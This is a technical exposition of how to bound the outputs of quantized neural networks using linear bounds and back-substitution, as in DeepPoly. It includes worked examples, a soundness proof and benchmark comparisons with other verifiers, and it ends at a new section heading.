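# Symbolic abstract interpretation of quantized neural networks by linear bounds and back-substitution

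## Quantized networks and the problem of bounding their outputs

A quantized neural network (QNN) stores its weights, biases and intermediate values as small integers, often of 4 to 8 bits, instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Engineers quantize networks before putting them on phones, cars and other embedded hardware because arithmetic on short integers needs less memory and much less energy. Google's TensorFlow Lite supports the conversion, and Tesla's driving computer works with 8-bit integers. But the conversion changes the function the network computes, because every layer must round its results to integers and clamp them to a fixed range.

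Testing shows how a quantized network behaves only on the inputs tried, so verification aims for a proof that covers every input in a region. One way to get such a proof is to compute bounds that the outputs always stay within. Symbolic abstract interpretation first gives each neuron a linear lower and upper bound, each written as a weighted sum of earlier neurons plus a constant. It then uses back-substitution, replacing the neurons in those sums with their own bounds, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. Researchers developed back-substitution for networks over the real numbers, where the usual non-linearity is ReLU, max(0, x). A quantized network also applies rounding and an upper limit at every hidden neuron, and the bounds have to account for both.

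### From real numbers to small integers

The most common scheme is symmetric uniform quantization, in which the representable values are evenly spaced and zero maps to zero. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022), a paper on bounding quantization error, defines this scheme, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses the same definition.

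A quantization configuration has three parts: whether the integers carry a sign, the total number of bits Q, and the number of fractional bits F. Unsigned integers run from 0 to 2^Q − 1, signed ones from −2^(Q−1) to 2^(Q−1) − 1. A real number x becomes the integer

x̂ = clamp(round(2^F · x), lowest, highest)

Here "round" picks the nearest integer. The clamp replaces values below the lowest representable integer with that integer, replaces values above the highest with the highest, and leaves other values unchanged. Dividing x̂ by 2^F gives an approximation of x.

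Signed integers with Q = 4 and F = 2 run from −8 to 7 and represent the values −2 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. A weight of 1.2 becomes 4.8 after scaling and 5 after rounding, so the quantized network in effect uses 1.25. A weight of 3 would become 12, which the clamp reduces to 7, so the network would use 1.75. Rounding changes a value by at most half a step (0.125 here), but the error from clamping has no such limit.

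Weights, biases, network inputs and hidden neurons each have their own configuration, with F_w, F_b, F_in and F_h fractional bits respectively. A hidden neuron computes its value in three steps.

1. It forms the weighted sum of its integer inputs and scales it: a = 2^(F_i) · (ŵ₁x̂₁ + … + ŵₙx̂ₙ) + 2^(F_h − F_b) · b̂. The number a is the pre-activation.
2. It rounds a to the nearest integer.
3. It clamps the result to the range from 0 to C, where C is the largest integer that the hidden configuration allows.

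The powers of two only align the scales. A product of a weight and a network input has F_w + F_in fractional bits, while the hidden layer's values have F_h, so F_i = F_h − F_w − F_in in the first hidden layer. From the next layer on, the incoming values already have F_h fractional bits, so F_i = −F_w.

The lower limit of 0 serves as the ReLU. As a function of the pre-activation, the neuron's output is a staircase. It stays at 0 until the pre-activation reaches one half, then rises in steps of one until it reaches C, where it stays. The output layer computes the same kind of scaled sum but doesn't round or clamp it. The result is in hidden-layer units, and a further division by 2^(F_h) converts it to the scale of the original network. Debbas and colleagues include this division in the definition of the network, whereas Zhang and colleagues apply it only when they compare the two networks.

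### The question that verification asks

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) state the problem as a formula with two conditions, one on inputs and one on outputs. The property holds if every input that satisfies the input condition produces an output that satisfies the output condition. An input that satisfies the first condition but whose output violates the second is a counterexample.

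The input condition usually describes a box around one known input, containing all integer vectors that differ from it by at most r in each coordinate. For an image classifier, the output condition might require the correct class to keep the highest score throughout the box, a property known as robustness. For a controller, it might require a command to stay within a safe range.

In principle one could run the network on every input in the box, since there are finitely many. A box with r = 3 around a pair of integers holds 49 inputs. For an image of 784 pixels and r = 1, it holds 3^784, a 375-digit number and far too many to enumerate. Bounding the outputs avoids the enumeration, because if every value between the lower and upper bounds satisfies the output condition, then so does every output the network can produce from the box.

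### Abstract interpretation in plain words

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a theory for analysing computer programs. The idea is to run a program once on a simple description of a set of inputs instead of on each input separately. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains the vocabulary with the function f(x) = x + 1.

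An abstract element describes a set of values. The simplest kind is an interval, such as [0, 10]. Its concretization is the set it describes, here every real number from 0 to 10. An abstract transformer maps abstract elements to abstract elements. For f(x) = x + 1, it adds 1 to both ends of the interval and returns [1, 11]. An abstract domain is a family of abstract elements together with their transformers.

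A transformer is sound if it never loses a possible result. Write γ for concretization and f# for the transformer that belongs to f. Soundness then requires, for every abstract element z, that

f(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(f#(z))

This means that f#(z) must describe every result of applying f to a value that z describes, though it may describe other values too. Composing sound transformers gives another sound transformer, so an analyst can write one for weighted sums, another for rounding and another for clamping, then apply them layer after layer to get a sound result for the entire network.

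An abstraction loses precision when it includes values that cannot occur. Suppose two variables are always equal and lie between 0 and 1. Their possible pairs form a diagonal line, but the smallest pair of intervals that contains them describes the full unit square, which allows every combination of values. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds their difference by [−1, 1], although it is always 0. This kind of loss occurs constantly in neural networks because every neuron in a layer reads the same inputs. The main reason to prefer linear forms to intervals is that they keep track of shared variables, so equal terms can cancel.

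They take more computation, however, and no description suits every case. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) notes that a function generally has no single best sound transformer. Polyhedra, which are sets bounded by linear inequalities, often give tighter results but require a lot of computation, while intervals scale well but give loose results.

The computed output set contains all of the network's real outputs, so if every value in the set satisfies the property, the network does too. If some value breaks the property, the result is "unknown", because that value may be a real output or one that only the approximation let in. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, calls a warning of the latter sort a false alarm. An "unknown" result may therefore be due to imprecision in the analysis rather than a fault in the network. Albarghouthi points out that one can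 always rewrite a network in a way that makes abstract interpretation lose most of its precision.

Cousot calls a method "complete" if it can prove every true property, and observes that no automatic tool can be complete for programs in general because the problem is undecidable. Completeness is possible for a quantized network on a bounded box, since the box contains finitely many inputs and trying them all would eventually settle any question about the network there. An incomplete analysis of a QNN therefore gives up completeness for speed.

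### Why a proof about the original network is not enough

Most verification tools analyse networks over the real numbers. One shortcut would be to verify the original network, then quantize it and assume that the property still holds.

That assumption is unreliable even for floating-point networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision, and argues that the full-precision model is the wrong target for verification. Henzinger and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who built attacks on the floating-point version of a network that a verifier had proved robust over the reals. Rounding is far coarser with four or eight bits, and Henzinger and colleagues conclude that verifying the real-valued or floating-point network gives no formal guarantee for the quantized one. *The Complexity of Verifying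 Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) makes the same criticism of current tools, and adds that for linear specifications the quantized problem is in NP, like its real-valued counterpart.

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) measured how often the shortcut fails in practice. They trained a classifier with 890 neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. For each of 300 test images, they tested whether changing each pixel by at most 1 (at most 2 for the last 100 images) could alter the predicted digit. They used an exact solver that reproduces the integer arithmetic bit by bit for the quantized networks, and Reluplex, an exact tool for real arithmetic, for the original. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, which left 244 for the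 comparison.

| Total bits | Original robust, quantized network attackable | Original attackable, quantized network robust | Accuracy of quantized network | Robust accuracy of quantized network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |

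The original network had an accuracy of 94.7% and a robust accuracy of 91.4%. At 6 bits, a proof of robustness for the original would have been false for the quantized network on a quarter of the images. Accuracy and robust accuracy stay about 3 to 5 points apart at every precision, which suggests that misclassified images count as robustness failures. If so, much of the 25% comes from lower accuracy at 6 bits rather than from new attacks. At 9 and 10 bits, the networks disagree on only one image in each direction. Even one failure in 244 images means that verifying only the original network does not prove the quantized one robust, but this shortcut is less risky at 10 bits than the 6-bit results suggest.

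Counterexamples also did not always transfer. Of the attacks that worked on the original network, 6% failed on the 7-bit network and 20% failed on the 10-bit one. Even when run directly on the 7-bit network, a gradient-based search for attacks missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images.

Adding bits can make a network less robust, so a property proved at 8 bits need not carry over to 10. Giacobbe and colleagues show this with a small network whose weights are all exact with a single fractional bit, so that only the intermediate results lose precision. For the same input, an output neuron takes the value 4 with one fractional bit, 2 with two and 3 with three. The competing output can reach 2.5 in the region they consider, so the version with two fractional bits can be attacked, while the versions with one and three are robust. Their networks cut off the fractional part, but rounding to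 the nearest value can also make a result fall and then rise as bits are added. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and (if ties go up) to 3/8 with three.

On individual images, adding bits did not always make the trained classifier more robust. Some images were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10. The classifier's overall robust accuracy never fell as bits were added, so this non-monotonicity would be easy to miss in an average, but it matters for a proof about a particular input.

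Quantization can worsen other properties even when the usual test scores barely change. In a second experiment, the same researchers trained a network to predict students' mathematics marks on a scale of 0 to 100, and computed the largest possible gap between its predictions for two students who differed only in gender. The gap was 15 marks at 9 and 10 bits and 22 marks at 6 bits, while the mean test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 throughout. More recently, 4-bit quantization of image models in *Recti-Q* (2026) barely changed accuracy on ordinary images but lowered one model's accuracy on images with altered contrast by 5.62 percentage points.

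The case for analysing the quantized network itself is therefore strong, but exact analysis is slow. In the MNIST experiment, the solver needed a median of 18 minutes per question at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits, for a network that is tiny by current standards. Sound but approximate bounds are meant to give usable answers in less time.

### A running example with a known answer

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. Write u₁ and u₂ for its real inputs. The original network computes

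- h₁ = ReLU(1.2u₁ − 0.2u₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−0.7u₁ + 0.8u₂)
- y = 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂

The weights use signed 4-bit integers with two fractional bits, so each one is multiplied by 4 and rounded. The inputs are unsigned 4-bit integers with four fractional bits, and the hidden neurons are unsigned 4-bit integers with two, which makes C = 15. Writing x₁ and x₂ for the integer inputs, the quantized network computes

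- h₁ = clamp(round((5x₁ − x₂) / 16), 0, 15)
- h₂ = clamp(round((−3x₁ + 3x₂) / 16), 0, 15)
- y = (h₁ + 3h₂) / 4

The input region is the box of radius 3 around the point (9, 6), so x₁ runs from 6 to 12 and x₂ from 3 to 9. The original network receives the same integers divided by 15, the largest input value. This adds a small mismatch, because with four fractional bits the integer 9 would represent 9/16 rather than 9/15.

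At the centre, (9, 6), the first pre-activation is 39/16, about 2.44, which rounds to 2. The second is −9/16, which rounds to −1, and the clamp raises it to 0. The output is 2/4 = 0.5 in hidden-layer units. Dividing by 4 again gives 0.125 on the original scale, compared with 0.192 from the original network.

Running all 49 inputs through the quantized network produces four different outputs: 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. **The exact output range is therefore 0.25 to 1.0 in hidden-layer units**, or 0.0625 to 0.25 on the original scale. The minimum occurs at (6, 7) and (6, 8), and the maximum at (6, 9), (12, 3) and (12, 4). At three inputs the first pre-activation lies exactly halfway between two integers, but the range is the same whether those ties are rounded up or down.

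Because of the staircase, moving from (6, 8) to the neighbouring input (6, 9) takes the quantized output from its minimum to its maximum. The second pre-activation rises from 6/16 to 9/16, and (6, 9) is the only input in the region where it rounds to 1. The same step raises the original network's output only from 0.215 to 0.248.

Over the 49 inputs, the original network's output lies between 0.124 and 0.276. The original network therefore satisfies the property "the output is at least 0.1" while the quantized network violates it, and the reverse holds for "the output is at most 0.26". Even with two hidden neurons, checking a property on the original network can give the wrong answer for the quantized network, whether that answer is yes or no.

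No hidden neuron in the example ever exceeds 4, so the example does not show the effect of the upper limit of 15. We compare the results of the analyses that follow with the range from 0.25 to 1.0. A sound analysis must return an interval that contains this range, and any width beyond 0.75 is imprecision.

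## Linear bounds and back-substitution in real-valued networks

The linear-bound methods for quantized networks build on DeepPoly, an analysis for networks that compute with real numbers. Singh, Gehr and colleagues designed it as a compromise between intervals and polyhedra (*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, 2019). Polyhedra are impractical for thousands of neurons because their number of inequalities can grow exponentially as the analysis moves through the network. DeepPoly also uses linear inequalities, but it keeps exactly one lower and one upper bound for each variable.

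### Two linear forms and two numbers per node

DeepPoly splits each hidden neuron into two nodes, one for the pre-activation and one for the output of the ReLU. It numbers the nodes so that each one comes after the nodes it reads. For node xᵢ it stores

- a lower linear form Lᵢ and an upper linear form Uᵢ
- a lower number loᵢ and an upper number hiᵢ

Each form of a node xᵢ is a constant plus a weighted sum of earlier nodes, v + w₁x₁ + … + wᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁, so repeatedly replacing variables with their forms must eventually end. The forms of a network input are constants. For example, an input between 0.4 and 0.8 has the lower form 0.4 and the upper form 0.8.

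The concretization is the set of all assignments of values to the nodes that satisfy

Lᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ(x) for every i

DeepPoly requires the interval from loᵢ to hiᵢ to contain every value that the forms allow for xᵢ, so the two numbers summarize the forms without narrowing the set that the forms define. Storing them saves time because the ReLU rule depends on the range of its input, and the analysis can look that range up.

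If xᵢ is a weighted sum b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, then both forms of xᵢ are that same expression, so this step loses no precision. Computing loᵢ and hiᵢ from the forms takes more work and uses back-substitution.

### Straight lines around ReLU

Take a node h = ReLU(a), where the pre-activation a lies between lo and hi. DeepPoly distinguishes three cases.

1. If hi ≤ 0, the output is always 0. Both forms and both numbers are 0.
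2. If lo ≥ 0, the output always equals a. Both forms are a, and the numbers stay lo and hi.
3. If lo < 0 < hi, the neuron is unstable. The kink of ReLU lies inside the range, so no single linear form describes the output, and DeepPoly uses a relaxation.

The upper line of the relaxation joins the two ends of the graph, (lo, 0) and (hi, hi):

h ≤ hi · (a − lo) / (hi − lo)

ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line between lo and hi. The obvious choices for the lower line are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, but h ≥ λa is also valid for any slope λ between 0 and 1, because λa is at most a when a is positive and at most 0 when a is negative.

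Keeping both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a would enclose the graph in a triangle, the smallest possible convex shape. But the alternatives multiply in later layers. If a weighted sum contains p unstable neurons with positive coefficients, each with two lower lines, the sum has 2^p possible lower forms. DeepPoly therefore keeps one line, with slope 0 or slope 1, and chooses the one that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. That area is

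- ½ · hi · (hi − lo) with slope 0
- ½ · (−lo) · (hi − lo) with slope 1

The rule therefore selects slope 0 when hi ≤ −lo, that is, when the range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and slope 1 otherwise. With slope 1, DeepPoly sets the lower number of h to lo, although ReLU never produces a negative value. It does this because the numbers must cover every value the forms permit, and the form h ≥ a alone permits negative values.

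A small area doesn't guarantee a tight bound on the network's output. Paulsen and Wang (2022) point out in *LinSyn* that the ideal criterion would be the precision of the whole analysis, such as the width of the final interval. That width depends on every neuron in the network, so optimizing it when choosing each line is impractical, and analysts instead use a measure computed for one neuron at a time.

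### The substitution procedure

Suppose the analysis needs a numeric upper bound for a pre-activation in a deep layer. The pre-activation's linear upper bound is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substituting the stored numeric bounds of those outputs would give a valid result, but this is the same calculation as interval arithmetic. Back-substitution instead proceeds as follows.

1. Start with the node's upper form.
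2. Replace each variable that has a positive coefficient by its upper form, and each variable that has a negative coefficient by its lower form.
3. Multiply out and collect the terms, so that each variable appears once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only network inputs remain.
5. Concretize by inserting the upper end of the range for inputs with positive coefficients and the lower end for inputs with negative ones.

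For a lower bound, the two choices in steps 2 and 5 swap. The sign matters because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality, so an upper bound on −2h requires a lower bound on h. Written as a formula, one round of substitution for an upper bound turns v + Σ wⱼxⱼ into

v + Σ ( max(0, wⱼ) · Uⱼ + min(0, wⱼ) · Lⱼ )

Back-substitution gives tighter bounds than intervals because it collects terms. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both range from −1 to 1, and two neurons, p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so the linear upper bounds are p ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and q ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding them cancels x₂ and leaves p + q ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Adding the numeric upper bounds of p and q, both 2, would give 4.

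The same cancellation helps to compare two outputs. In the full example, one output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. Subtracting these intervals shows only that the difference is at least −1. When the analysis treats the difference as one more node and substitutes back, a hidden neuron that feeds both outputs cancels out. The lower bound becomes 1, which proves that the first output is always larger.

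Back-substitution can improve the bound even though replacing a ReLU by a line always makes the expression looser. Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, describe this as a trade-off, because each step back also lets the analysis concretize the expression over more exact ranges. At the inputs, the ranges are exact and the variables can vary independently, so concretization itself loses nothing. It is also valid to stop before reaching the inputs and insert the stored numbers at that point. Singh and colleagues suggest doing so to save time, or substituting all the way back for only some of the neurons.

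### Proof of soundness

For every input in the region, the value of each node lies between its two forms and between its two numbers. The proof is by induction on the nodes, in the order of computation.

For a network input, the claim holds by definition of the region.

Now take a weighted sum xᵢ and assume that the claim holds for all earlier nodes. Its forms are correct because they equal the sum. For the upper number, let e₁, e₂, … be the successive expressions that substitution produces. The first, e₁, is the upper form itself, so xᵢ ≤ e₁(x). Suppose that xᵢ ≤ eₛ(x), where eₛ = v + Σ wⱼxⱼ. Each coefficient is the sum of its positive part, max(0, wⱼ), and its negative part, min(0, wⱼ). By assumption, Lⱼ(x) ≤ xⱼ ≤ Uⱼ(x), so

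- max(0, wⱼ) · xⱼ ≤ max(0, wⱼ) · Uⱼ(x)
- min(0, wⱼ) · xⱼ ≤ min(0, wⱼ) · Lⱼ(x)

Adding these inequalities over all j gives eₛ(x) ≤ eₛ₊₁(x), and therefore xᵢ ≤ eₛ₊₁(x). Each round removes the variable with the highest index, so after finitely many rounds only a constant remains, which is hiᵢ. The argument for loᵢ is the same with the inequalities reversed.

The last kind of node is a ReLU. Its pre-activation lies between lo and hi by assumption, so DeepPoly has selected the right case. The forms are exact in the two stable cases. In the unstable case, the upper line is valid because ReLU is convex, and the lower line is valid for any slope between 0 and 1. This completes the induction.

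The proof depends on processing the layers in order, because the lines for a layer are valid only over the ranges already computed for it. One wrong range in an early layer could therefore invalidate every later bound. The proof also assumes exact real arithmetic, so an implementation must allow for its own floating-point errors.

ReLU appears only in the last step of the proof. Any other non-linear function can replace it, given a lower and an upper line proven to bound the function over the known range. A quantized neuron needs such lines for rounding and clamping.

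### Cost and measured performance

If no layer has more than n nodes, one round of substitution can take about n² multiplications, because each of n variables may expand into n terms. Singh and colleagues therefore estimate that bounding one node in a network of L layers takes on the order of n² · L operations. Bounding all the nodes, of which there are up to n · L, takes on the order of n³ · L². Interval arithmetic takes about n operations per node and n² · L in total. The ReLU rule adds only a constant amount of work per node because it uses stored numbers.

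The nodes of a layer don't depend on each other, so an implementation can bound them in parallel. GPUPoly, a version for graphics processors, does this. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, it is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks, though not on those trained with projected gradient descent, a method that uses attacks as training examples.

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ, a zonotope-based analysis that represents every neuron as a linear form over shared noise symbols ranging from −1 to 1. They tested robustness on MNIST digits, using those of the first 100 images that each network classified correctly. With pixel changes of up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, DeepPoly proved 69% of the images robust for a fully connected network of 1,810 hidden units, against 46% for DeepZ. For a network of 4,106 hidden units, the figures were 79% and 58%.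 DeepPoly was also up to 4 times faster on the smaller network and up to 2.5 times faster on the larger.

The results were different for convolutional networks. On the largest one, with 88,500 hidden units, both analyses proved 97% of the images robust, but DeepPoly took 400 seconds on average and DeepZ took 133. Singh and colleagues attribute DeepPoly's longer running times to the sparse weighted sums in convolutional layers, which DeepZ's representation exploits better. On another network, with 34,688 hidden units, DeepZ proved 79% of the images robust to changes of up to 0.2 and DeepPoly proved 78%. For changes of up to 0.3, DeepZ proved 37% and DeepPoly 43%. These results don't support the paper's statement that DeepPoly is always more precise.

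### The running example over the real numbers

In the original network from Zhang and colleagues, u₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and u₂ from 0.2 to 0.6. DeepPoly computes the following, where a₁ and a₂ are the two pre-activations.

| Node | Lower form | Upper form | Lower number | Upper number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.2u₁ − 0.2u₂ | 1.2u₁ − 0.2u₂ | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| a₂ | −0.7u₁ + 0.8u₂ | −0.7u₁ + 0.8u₂ | −0.40 | 0.20 |
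| h₁ | a₁ | a₁ | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| h₂ | 0 | a₂/3 + 0.133 | 0 | 0.20 |
| y | 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂ | 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂ | 0.108 | 0.327 |

The first hidden neuron is always active, so its ReLU has no effect. The second is unstable. Its upper line is 0.2(a₂ + 0.4)/0.6, which simplifies to a₂/3 + 0.133. The range of a₂ extends further below zero than above it, so the lower line has slope 0 under the area rule. The area between the lines is 0.06 with slope 0 and would be 0.12 with slope 1.

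Both weights in the output are positive, so the upper bound uses the upper forms of h₁ and h₂:

y ≤ 0.3a₁ + 0.7(a₂/3 + 0.133)

y ≤ 0.3(1.2u₁ − 0.2u₂) + 0.233(−0.7u₁ + 0.8u₂) + 0.093

y ≤ 0.197u₁ + 0.127u₂ + 0.093

Both coefficients are positive in the last line. Inserting u₁ = 0.8 and u₂ = 0.6 gives **an upper bound of 0.327**.

Interval arithmetic multiplies the upper bounds of h₁ and h₂ by their weights and gets 0.3 · 0.92 + 0.7 · 0.20 = 0.416. No input produces an output close to that value. The first neuron reaches 0.92 only when u₁ = 0.8 and u₂ = 0.2, and the second reaches 0.20 only when u₁ = 0.4 and u₂ = 0.6. Interval arithmetic loses the fact that the two neurons depend on the same inputs in opposite ways. In the linear form, u₁ has a coefficient of 0.36 from the first neuron and −0.163 from the second, which partly cancel.

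The true maximum is 0.276, at u₁ = 0.8 and u₂ = 0.2. The interval bound exceeds it by 0.140 and the back-substitution bound by 0.051, so back-substitution removes nearly two thirds of the excess.

There is no such improvement in the lower bound. Slope 0 replaces h₂ by 0, which leaves y ≥ 0.36u₁ − 0.06u₂, and the minimum of that expression over the box is 0.108. Intervals give the same figure. The true minimum over the real-valued box is 0.123, at u₁ = 0.4 and u₂ = 0.35. (It is slightly below the 0.124 found earlier because u₂ = 0.35 doesn't correspond to an integer input.)

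A slope of 1 would give a worse lower bound, −0.004. With a slope of 3/28, about 0.107, the two contributions of u₂ cancel, so the lower form becomes 0.3075u₁ and its minimum is 0.123, the true value. The area rule thus picks the better of the two slopes it considers, but the best slope lies between them. Finding that slope requires knowing how the output combines h₂ with h₁, which can't be determined from the area of a single relaxation.

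### Carrying expressions forward instead

Back-substitution works from a neuron back to the inputs, whereas the analysis by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* works forward. It gives each network input a symbol and carries expressions in these symbols towards the output. If a ReLU is always active, the neuron keeps its weighted sum as an expression, and if it is always inactive, the expression is 0. For an unstable ReLU, the analysis introduces a new symbol that can take any value from 0 to the neuron's upper bound, and later expressions use that symbol.

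This works well as long as neurons are stable. One of their examples has inputs x from 4 to 6 and y from 3 to 4, hidden neurons ReLU(2x + 3y) and ReLU(x − y), and an output that subtracts the second neuron from the first. Both neurons are always active, so the output is exactly x + 4y, which ranges from 16 to 22. Interval arithmetic gives 14 to 24. If y instead ranges from 4.5 to 5, the second neuron becomes unstable, and the output is 2x + 3y − s, where s is a fresh symbol that ranges from 0 to 1.5. The bounds are then 20 and 27.

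In the running example, h₂ is unstable and becomes a fresh symbol s between 0 and 0.2. The output is 0.36u₁ − 0.06u₂ + 0.7s, whose upper bound is 0.276 + 0.140 = 0.416. Forward propagation does no better here than intervals because s is independent of the inputs, so it can be 0.2 even where u₁ = 0.8 and the neuron actually outputs 0. DeepPoly's upper line instead bounds h₂ in terms of a₂, which depends on the inputs.

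A fresh symbol s does preserve the dependence between later neurons that contain it, so s cancels when the network subtracts one of them from the other. Back-substitution gets the same cancellation by collecting the coefficients of a neuron before replacing it. A forward analysis that stored only a lower and an upper form over the inputs would lose this cancellation, because it would use the shared neuron's upper form in one place and its lower form in the other.

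In practice, the benefit of forward propagation depends on how many neurons are unstable. Yang and colleagues tested a network with 1,800 hidden neurons on one MNIST image, letting every pixel within δ of full brightness become brighter. They counted the neurons that each analysis could show were always active or always inactive.

| δ | Intervals | Zonotopes | Intervals with forward propagation |
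|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 469 | 770 | 1,773 |
| 0.4 | 271 | 350 | 741 |
| 0.6 | 177 | 200 | 263 |

At δ = 0.1, forward propagation settles nearly all the neurons. At δ = 0.6, it settles about 15% of them, not far above the 10% that plain intervals settle. Adding zonotopes to forward propagation didn't change these counts. Yang and colleagues prove that it never does for fully connected networks on any box of inputs, because their zonotopes, like intervals, lose all relations at an unstable ReLU.

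### Where back-substitution loses precision

DeepPoly loses precision only at unstable neurons. The gap between the upper line and ReLU is widest at the kink, where it equals −lo · hi / (hi − lo). A wider range widens this gap, and the gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next and make more neurons unstable. The bounds therefore loosen quickly as the input region grows.

In the running example, the upper form of y reaches its maximum at u₁ = 0.8 and u₂ = 0.6. There a₂ is −0.08, so h₂ is 0 and the true output is 0.252. But the upper line of h₂ gives 0.107, which adds 0.075 to the output and produces the bound of 0.327. The upper form is exact at the network's true maximum, where u₂ = 0.2, but its slope is wrong, so its own maximum is at u₂ = 0.6 instead.

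Summing several relaxations can lose further precision. Zelazny and colleagues examine this using the same sum p + q as above. The upper line for p is exact only at the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the upper line for q only at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No input makes both exact, so the combined form x₁ + 2 lies above p + q everywhere, by at least 1. Zelazny and colleagues call such a bound "detached". Lowering it to x₁ + 1 excludes no value of p + q and reduces the upper bound on the sum from 3 to 2, the true maximum.

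Their method, DeepMIP, makes this correction during back-substitution. Each time it replaces a layer of ReLUs by lines, it considers the error E, defined as the new expression minus the old one. The old expression equals the new one minus E, and therefore

max(old) ≤ max(new) − min(E)

Ordinary back-substitution uses only the fact that E is never negative. DeepMIP computes the smallest value of E and subtracts it. Minimizing E is hard in general because E contains ReLUs, but each problem involves only one layer of them. A mixed-integer programming solver, which decides whether each unstable ReLU is on or off, can often find the minimum quickly. At the first hidden layer, DeepMIP uses the solver to maximize the remaining expression directly, without using lines.

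In the paper's worked example, a network with three inputs, plain back-substitution gives an upper bound of 6.6 for the output. DeepMIP finds a minimum error of 0.4 in the second hidden layer and a maximum of 6.4 for the expression that remains at the first hidden layer, so the bound becomes 6.4 − 0.4 = 6.0. This bound is exact because the input (1, −1, 0) produces an output of 6.

In the running example, the subtraction would change nothing, because the upper form already touches the function and the smallest error is 0. Solving the first hidden layer directly would still give the exact maximum of 0.276, because that layer is the only hidden one and the solver would in effect be analysing the entire network.

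For a neuron in layer k, DeepMIP must solve k such problems. MiniMIP, a variant that needs less computation, solves only the one at the first hidden layer. This is the variant Zelazny and colleagues tested. They tried to prove robustness for correctly classified images among the first 1,000 MNIST test images, a total of 3,829 queries over four networks. For comparison, they ran PRIMA, which bounds groups of neurons together, and their own implementation of α-CROWN, which back-substitutes with optimized slopes for the lower lines. The table gives the number of images each method proved robust.

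| Hidden layers × neurons | Largest pixel change | α-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 207 | 504 | 581 |
| 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 223 | 427 | 463 |
| 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 349 | 652 | 709 |
| 8 × 200 | 0.015 | 308 | 600 | 625 |
| Total | | 1,087 | 2,183 | 2,378 |

MiniMIP proved more than twice as many images robust as α-CROWN and 195 more than PRIMA, but it was about 5.6 times slower than α-CROWN and 2.5 times slower than PRIMA. The comparison with α-CROWN is more informative because MiniMIP was built on the same code and differed only in treating the first hidden layer exactly. MiniMIP's lead over PRIMA was smaller in the networks with eight hidden layers (36 and 25 images) than in those with five (77 and 57). That fits a method that improves only one layer, though four networks are too few to establish a trend. The experiment doesn't measure how much subtracting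 errors in later layers would add.

### Optimized slopes, case splits and newer variants

In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) call DeepPoly one of the most widely used analyses of its kind. Their system, Neuton, compiles a short description of an analysis (about 20 lines for DeepPoly) into code that processes whole layers at once, which makes new variants easier to try. One such variant, SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks in their tests and was at least as fast on half of them.

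Methods with optimized slopes, such as α-CROWN, replace the area rule with a numerical search for the lower slopes that give the best final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the bound is sound whenever the search stops. In the running example, an ideal search would find the slope of 3/28 and raise the lower bound from 0.108 to the exact 0.123. The upper bound would stay at 0.327 because it does not depend on the lower line of h₂.

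Branching removes that remaining error by splitting an unstable neuron into two cases. If a₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and the output is 0.36u₁ − 0.06u₂, which is at most 0.276. If a₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = a₂ and the output is −0.13u₁ + 0.5u₂, which is at most 0.248. The larger of the two, 0.276, is the exact maximum. The number of cases can double with every neuron the verifier splits. Good linear bounds therefore still help, because each neuron they show to be stable needs no split. When Yang and colleagues supplied the bounds from forward propagation to the exact solver Reluplex, the total time for 25 queries fell from 9.2 hours to 1.4 hours, although two queries took a few seconds longer.

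Other work extends the method to new activation functions. Experts usually derive the lines for each function by hand and prove them sound. Paulsen and Wang automated this task with LinSyn, a tool that samples the function, fits candidate lines to the samples, uses a solver to check that the lines are valid over the whole range, and adjusts them if they aren't. For functions such as Swish, defined as x · sigmoid(x), the final bounds were often 2 to 5 times tighter than those of auto_LiRPA, a general tool that splits the function into simpler operations and bounds each one separately.

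## Integer interval analysis of quantized networks

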